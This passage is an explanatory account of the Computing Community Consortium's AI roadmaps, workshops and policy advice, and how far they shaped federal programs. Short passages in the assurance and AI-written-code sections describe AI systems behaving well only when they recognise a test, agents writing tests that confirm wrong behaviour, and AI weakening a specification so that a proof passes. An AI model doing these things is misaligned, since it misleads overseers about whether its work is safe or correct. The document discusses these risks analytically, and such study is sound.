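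Much less came of the other two parts of the infrastructure. The model for the research challenges was RoboCup, a robot soccer competition in which teams share their methods after each contest and rewrite the rules as the field advances. Gil and Selman thought contests with million-dollar prizes produced narrow solutions that didn't carry over to other problems. Yet the best-known federal AI contest since then, the Defense Department's AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, paid millions of dollars in prizes for systems that find and fix software flaws.

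The government doesn't appear to have built an AI-ready hospital or home of the kind the roadmap described. Some institutes partly fill this role in education. One led by the University of Colorado works closely with teachers and has brought its classroom tools and lessons to more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators, according to NSF. But its researchers work in schools the institute doesn't run, without the permanent staff or dedicated data systems that Gil and Selman thought such research needed.

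### Training and existing grants

The workforce plan had eight parts, from school curricula to retraining for adults. None had a numerical target or a budget, so almost any training program could count as progress. The institutes train students, and in July 2026 NSF made the first awards under CyberAICorps, which extends an older cybersecurity scholarship program. It gives scholarships in AI and cybersecurity to students who agree to work for the government afterwards.

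Gil and Selman wanted significant growth in the participation of women and other underrepresented groups. The government reversed course on this goal in 2025, when NSF canceled more than a thousand grants, many of them meant to increase such participation, because they no longer fitted the agency's priorities.

Another part of the roadmap may be out of date. It called for many technicians to collect, clean and label data, and for programs to retrain workers from declining technical jobs as AI engineers. AI models now do much of that labeling and programming, so a government that followed this advice on a large scale might have trained people for jobs that were about to change.

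The roadmap's last recommendation was to increase existing AI grants and not use them to pay for the new centers. Gil and Selman argued that agencies were already turning down competitive proposals for lack of money. NSF's total budget was about $8.1 billion in 2019 and $9.06 billion in both 2024 and 2025. For 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut it by 57 percent, to $3.9 billion. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, a little more than in 2019 in cash but clearly less after inflation.

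AI has done better than the rest of NSF. The agency put its annual spending on AI at about $500 million in 2020 and now puts it at over $700 million. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI as one of two "frontier initiatives", alongside quantum information science. The increase in spending exceeds inflation but leaves NSF well below the average of about $960 million a year that Congress authorized in the 2020 Act. It is hard to tell how much of the increase reached the ordinary grants that the roadmap recommended protecting. At full strength, the institutes alone could account for more than half of the extra $200 million, although other agencies and companies pay for some of them.

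NSF also needs staff to spend its budget. In February 2025 it dismissed 168 employees, about a tenth of its staff, and then took back roughly half of them. Its director resigned in April, and more than a year later the agency still had only an official "performing the duties of" director. In May it announced plans to abolish all 37 of its research divisions and to sharply reduce the number of visiting academics who serve as program officers. Program officers choose the reviewers and recommend which proposals to fund, so losing them can slow research even when Congress protects the money.

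### How much of this came from the roadmap

The best evidence of the CCC's influence is in two emails that NSF officials sent to researchers when the institutes program opened. Erwin Gianchandani, then acting head of NSF's computing directorate, wrote that the program came "on the heels of a recent community visioning effort for AI research" (Gianchandani, in *NSF news*). Henry Kautz, who ran the NSF division responsible for AI, thanked the scientific community for helping to shape it. The call for proposals bases the program on a federal AI research plan of June 2019, which it describes as "informed by visioning activities in the scientific community".

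None of these passages names the roadmap. Gianchandani almost certainly meant it, since the CCC had published it two months earlier and he had once been the CCC's director. But "on the heels of" only describes timing, and in the same paragraph he put the June plan and President Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI first.

Those documents suggest that the agencies were going to do something like this anyway. The federal AI research plan of October 2016, two years before the first roadmap workshop, already called for long-term investment in AI research, shared datasets and testing environments, and attention to the AI workforce. The 2019 plan kept all of these. The February order directed agencies to make AI research a priority and to give researchers better access to federal data and computing. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *NSF Issues New Solicitation for National Artificial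 Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* attributes the institutes to the 2019 plan and doesn't mention the roadmap as a source.

The design of the institutes supports the same conclusion, since NSF seems to have started from a format it already used. Kautz told researchers that the awards were on the scale of NSF's Engineering Research Centers and twice the size of its Expeditions, two existing kinds of grant. Of the six themes in the first competition, trustworthy AI matches a center the roadmap proposed, and machine learning and education overlap more loosely with its ideas. Agriculture looks more like the choice of a partner agency. It also seems unlikely that NSF could have recruited four other departments and lined up $200 million in the nine weeks after the final report, though officials could have read the drafts from March onward.

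The roadmap also took ideas from the government. One of its main requests was for an Open Knowledge Network, a public version of the fact databases that companies kept to themselves. Gil and Selman based the network's desired features on the report of a federal workshop from October 2017. NSF later paid for a prototype, but the CCC can't take full credit for it because the agencies had already discussed the idea before the roadmap.

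The roadmap's links to the NAIRR involve more people. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who co-led one of the roadmap workshops, served on the NAIRR task force, and Gianchandani was one of its first co-chairs. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had Gil and Selman's slides in its files, recommended a national AI research resource in 2020. These links are documented, but it is an inference that the slides or the workshops changed anyone's mind. Another strong candidate is a separate campaign for a national research cloud, which Li and John Etchemendy, also of Stanford, led in 2020 and many universities supported. That campaign could explain Li's place on the task force at least as well as the roadmap does.

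The requests that went beyond what agencies had already planned are a better test of the roadmap's influence. The most distinctive were for $100 million centers, permanent laboratories in hospitals and homes, and challenges that researchers would govern themselves. The government adopted none of them at anything like the proposed scale. Programs did follow where the roadmap agreed with existing federal plans. This is roughly what one would expect if the CCC had helped officials justify programs they already favored, and perhaps start them a little sooner or make them a little larger. Such help can matter when agencies compete for money, but it is much less than creating the institutes or the NAIRR.

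## The consortium's other AI reports, advice and programs

The CCC published on AI before the roadmap and has continued since, mostly in shorter documents with smaller funding requests. Some propose research, some introduce the field to a new president's staff, and many are responses to questions from federal agencies.

### The 2016 papers and the robotics roadmaps

In June 2016 the CCC, AAAI and the White House science office held a public workshop in Washington called Artificial Intelligence for Social Good. Its themes were cities, the environment, health and public welfare. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft gave one keynote, and Lynn Overmann, a White House adviser, gave the other, on criminal justice, as Wright (2016) recounts in *The Future of AI*. The workshop was part of a White House series in which each meeting covered a different AI topic. This one covered AI's benefits, and another in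 Pittsburgh covered safety and control, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2016).

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, referred to the workshops in a report on AI later that year. The council also had 161 written responses from the public to draw on, so individual recommendations are hard to trace back to the CCC.

Another CCC paper of that year, *Accelerating Science*, called for software that would work with scientists at every stage of research, from choosing a question to designing the experiment and interpreting the result. This was a good subject, given how much AI has since contributed to mathematics. But the paper's proposals relied heavily on formal models of the processes that scientists study, and in mathematics general-purpose language models succeeded first.

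Researchers have revised the US Robotics Roadmap several times since its first edition in 2009, which the CCC credits for the National Robotics Initiative. *Next Generation Robotics*, a 2016 white paper listed on the CCC's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* page, gives the roadmaps less credit. Leaders of the roadmap helped write the paper, which describes the roadmaps as useful for charting the field and measuring progress, but not directly aligned with the initiative. Both accounts could be true if the roadmap helped start a program that later diverged from it.

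The CCC used the roadmap format again in 2026, this time for civilian drones and over nine years instead of 20. According to the CCC, *Computing on the Fly* identifies 12 technical challenges to solve by 2035, with the first milestones in 2028, and a follow-up brief assigns tasks to research funders, policymakers, companies and universities.

### How to show that an autonomous system is safe

An autonomous system acts without direct control by a human operator. Before such a system flies passengers or drives on public roads, people need good reasons to think it will behave acceptably. Engineers call the work of supplying those reasons assurance. Two federal working groups, one on robotics and one on networked physical systems, asked for workshops on the subject. More than 100 people took part in three meetings between October 2019 and July 2020, according to slides in *Assured Autonomy* by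 Topcu, the University of Texas engineer who chaired the meetings.

In the established approach, engineers write down what the machine must do, then test it. Sometimes they also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design meets the written requirement under certain assumptions. This approach works best for machines like airliners and nuclear plants, whose operators can restrict the operating conditions and handle unusual situations themselves. The workshop report *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) explains why it fails for autonomous systems. Often no one has written a precise requirement. The surroundings change in ways that no one listed in advance. A system that learns while it operates may also no longer be the system the engineers checked.

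Their answer was to treat the parts of a system differently. Engineers may be able to prove that a car's control software always brakes in time when it receives a correct report of an obstacle. They cannot do the same for the neural network that detects the obstacle, because no one can completely define how a pedestrian looks to a camera, so the evidence for that part has to be statistical. To be 95 percent confident that a network fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure, and the trials have to resemble the conditions the car will meet.

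The next step is to combine the two kinds of evidence. If the control software is safe whenever detection is correct, and detection is correct 99.9 percent of the time, the whole system is safe at least 99.9 percent of the time. Real systems have many more parts, and their failures can be related, so the calculation is rarely this simple. Topcu and colleagues said research was needed on better methods for combining guarantees. They also wanted designs that limit the influence of any part that is hard to verify and check its outputs before the rest of the system acts on them.

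Any such argument depends on assumptions that can stop being true once the system is in use. The workshop's participants therefore wanted engineers to replace a single check before release with provisional approval, and then keep testing the assumptions and revising the design.

A proposed mission to Jupiter's moon Europa illustrates how hard this can be. The lander would have about 20 days to choose a site, dig 10 centimeters into the ice and analyze at least three samples. It could not wait for instructions from Earth each time something went wrong, so it would have to make its own decisions on a surface where no one has tested it. Regulators on Earth have a milder version of the same problem, because some of the safety evidence they want before allowing a system into wide use comes only from wide use. Topcu and colleagues thought certification could help through calculated risks, but they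 didn't say how large a risk would be acceptable.

Human supervision is only a partial solution, because the handover from system to person can itself cause an accident, for instance if the warning comes late or leaves out something important. Workshop participants also worried that shielding manufacturers from liability would give them less reason to build safe vehicles.

The report's first finding, "No good can come from autonomy without proper assurance", is too strong, because a robot vacuum cleaner can clean floors without a safety proof. The warning in the introduction that excessive requirements could stifle innovation is more sensible.

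A more serious limitation is that neither the workshop nor the roadmap considered a system that behaves well because it has recognized a test. Thirty thousand clean trials of such a system would prove very little. Continued checking during use would help more, which is a good reason to prefer the workshop's approach over one-time certification.

The main recommendation was a network of institutes on autonomy. CRA and the federal program that had sponsored the workshops were to set up a working group to design the network and help it advocate for the network. The government doesn't appear to have created such a network. Topcu's slides also included the possibility of adding assured autonomy to a fourth round of the National Robotics Initiative, but NSF ended the initiative after the third. The closest later effort was probably a $20 million NSF program on the safety of systems that learn,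 which opened in 2023 with support from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its subject is nearly the same, but that alone doesn't show that the report led to it.

### Software written by AI

By 2026 the CCC was addressing a similar problem in ordinary software. In February it held a two-day workshop in San Francisco with the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, as Mackoul (2026) describes in *Recap*. *Beyond Code*, the resulting report by Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026), starts with surveys in which 84 to 90 percent of developers used AI tools. AI can now produce code much faster than people can check it. AI agents may write tests that cover a whole program but confirm the wrong behavior, so a high test score can be misleading. When no person wrote the code, there may be no one who remembers why it works the way it does.

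The most ambitious of the nine recommendations is to have AI write both a program and a formal specification, which states precisely what the program must do. Separate software would try to prove that the two agree. If that failed, the AI would receive a diagnosis and revise both until the proof succeeded.

This could make checking much less work, but an AI that can revise both could also get its proof by weakening the specification. Suppose a bank wants a program that never lets an account go below zero. The AI might add an exception for two simultaneous withdrawals, after which the proof would succeed but the bank would still lose money. Burns and colleagues partly address this elsewhere. They want AI systems to ask users what they mean and to record how each requirement changed, though someone would still have to read that record.

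Some of the other proposals need less new science. One AI model could write a program and a different model could attack it, which makes it less likely that both miss the same flaw. AI could also translate old code into languages that prevent common memory errors. The CCC also repeats its request for university computing power, this time through a mix of industry funding and national programs.

The report is weaker on creativity. Burns and colleagues argued that AI is less likely to produce truly novel ideas because it learns from historical data and tends toward its center. They may be right about typical output, but AI had disproved Erdős's conjecture three months before they published, so learning from old data clearly doesn't rule out new results.

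### Papers for new administrations

The CCC also writes short papers for officials who take office after a presidential election. After the 2016 election it produced a series on intelligent infrastructure, meaning roads, power grids and other public systems equipped with sensors and software. These papers are now part of the CRA's Quadrennial Papers series, which *CCC Quadrennial Papers* summarizes.

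Seven of the 18 papers in the 2020 round have AI in their titles. Most were about making AI more useful or dependable, for example by running it close to its users or improving simulations. *Next Wave Artificial Intelligence* dealt with systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. A paper on AI and cooperation proposed research on how groups of people and AI systems could work together while people kept control. Another, on AI's effects on society, called for computer scientists to work with other disciplines on bias, privacy and inequality. An update to the infrastructure series added lessons from the pandemic.

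The five CCC papers in the next round, released in January 2025, cover software speed, encryption, cybersecurity, robotics education and the protection of vulnerable people. None is mainly about AI. CRA partly filled that gap soon afterwards with papers on AI in health care and on preparing workers for AI, according to Hazenbush in *CRA Releases Three New Quadrennial Papers*. The CCC's own next substantial contribution was a white paper that July, *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, on what might follow today's large neural networks.

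There is little evidence that officials used any of these papers. The January release was well timed for an incoming administration, but the papers soon had to compete with a lot of other advice. Early the next month the White House asked the public for suggestions for a national AI plan and received 8,755 responses, according to *CRA Responds to White House Request for Information*. CRA sent one of them, with help from CCC council members.

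*Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024) lists ten priorities for AI research and policy. It resembles these papers, but Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues wrote it as leaders of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a separate project based at Stanford, and it mentions no role for the CCC. Some people have contributed to both groups' work. Horvitz spoke at the CCC's 2016 workshop, and Greg Hager, a former CCC chair, helped write the Stanford project's first report.

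Several of the ten priorities could have come from the CCC, such as keeping talented researchers in universities and giving them more computing power. The last priority is for governments and researchers to study possible catastrophes, including AI-designed pathogens and "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems", and to prohibit the deployment of powerful systems that fail to meet safety standards. The 2019 roadmap had nothing comparable. Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, so concern about losing control also existed inside the industry.

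### Advice to agencies on AI risk

The CCC responds to federal requests for information (RFIs) more often than it used to. Its list, *CCC Responds to the Community*, has one response for 2016 and ten for 2023, five of them about AI. The agencies choose the questions, so a change in the CCC's answers may reflect new concerns in government as much as new thinking among researchers.

The 2016 response to a broad White House request about the future of AI reported on the social good workshop. In 2018 the government asked how to update its AI research plan, and the CCC hoped officials would "view this roadmapping effort as an input from the computing research community". Four scientific societies, AAAI, ACM, SIAM and the CCC's parent organization, CRA, endorsed the CCC's comments on 26 October in their *RFI Response* (2018). The first roadmap workshop was still almost three weeks away, so the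 CCC was offering the roadmap as the community's input before the community had met to work on it.

By 2023 chatbots had made AI risk a political subject, and the president's science advisers asked for advice on generative AI. In its response, the CCC recommended regulation, technical work and education, and stressed that academic research could do much to reduce the risks. It again promoted academic research in a separate response that year on national AI priorities (Hunter, 2023, *The CCC Responds to OSTP's Request for Information on National Priorities*). Universities probably do have a useful role here, since they don't sell the products they study. But the advice wasn't specific enough to help an agency decide which risks to address first.

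The CCC was much more specific in March 2026, when it helped CRA respond to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) described several ways agents can go wrong. There is no settled method for giving an agent the passwords and permissions it needs. One compromised agent can corrupt the decisions of others within hours. Agents with conflicting goals may use methods "that human operators would not sanction or approve of". This comes closer to the problem of alignment than the roadmap did, because the agent itself can make the harmful choice.

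They mainly asked NIST to turn the slogan "human in the loop" into testable rules. Under those rules, an organization using AI to write code would name the people responsible for it, require their approval at set points, document what the agent changed, and measure whether the oversight was adequate.

This is hard to reconcile with *Beyond Code*, published five months later, in which Burns and colleagues concluded that the volume of AI-written code makes traditional human auditing impossible. Manish Parashar of the University of Utah helped write both. Perhaps people could approve the requirements and the riskiest changes while software checks the rest, but NIST's rules would then have to define which changes are risky.

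Parts of the response are less convincing. Greenstadt and colleagues wrote that there is currently no way to audit an agent's actions. Developers can already log the commands an agent runs, though the reasons for those commands may not be clear from the log. The response also gives the impression that agents routinely improve themselves through trial and error while they work. Many agents keep notes, but the underlying model usually stays the same until its developer retrains it.

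The authors also objected to one university system's plan for "AI Risk Officers" who would approve AI research in advance. They doubted that enough qualified people existed and feared that whole fields could stall. Both concerns are reasonable, but universities already require advance approval for experiments on people and for some work with dangerous microbes, and the response doesn't explain why research on risky agents should be different. The CCC was again advising the government on a matter in which its members had a stake.

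NIST staff later summarized all the responses in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents create new security threats and that existing security practices need to change, and they wanted guidance and standards from government. The CCC's advice was in line with that consensus, which makes it more credible but also makes any separate influence hard to detect.

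Task forces do some of the CCC's work on these subjects. The Computing Research Association lists five current ones, including AI Futures and a group on trustworthy and secure software. The list does not include the Responsible Computing task force, which dealt with the social and ethical effects of computing.

### Fellowships and publicity

The CCC's most direct help to individual researchers has been the Computing Innovation Fellows program, which gave new PhDs temporary research jobs when universities were hiring fewer people. NSF paid for it after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic. The 2009 and 2020 rounds each supported about 60 fellows, and further rounds followed in 2010, 2011 and 2021. Measuring the program's effect on careers would require comparing fellows with similar applicants who missed out. The CCC also sponsors Blue Sky Ideas tracks at conferences, which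 reward speculative papers that ordinary reviewers might reject as unfinished. *Truth Without Comprehension*, by Runlong Yu and Xiaowei Jia, won first place at a 2025 data mining conference for its discussion of what they call a fourth crisis in mathematics.

For a wider audience, the CCC runs a podcast called *Catalyzing Computing* and a blog, whose Great Innovative Ideas series features individual research projects. It has also tried less formal methods, including a card game that it says 57 people played at a CRA meeting in July 2026. Teams combined a type of computing with a field such as agriculture and pitched the result. The CCC also organizes sessions at the annual meetings of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), where it can reach journalists and scientists from other fields. In February 2026 Parashar moderated its panel in Phoenix on AI's impact on society.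 The speakers included Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon, Carla Gomes of Cornell and Elham Tabassi, and the CCC described the room as crowded with researchers and reporters.
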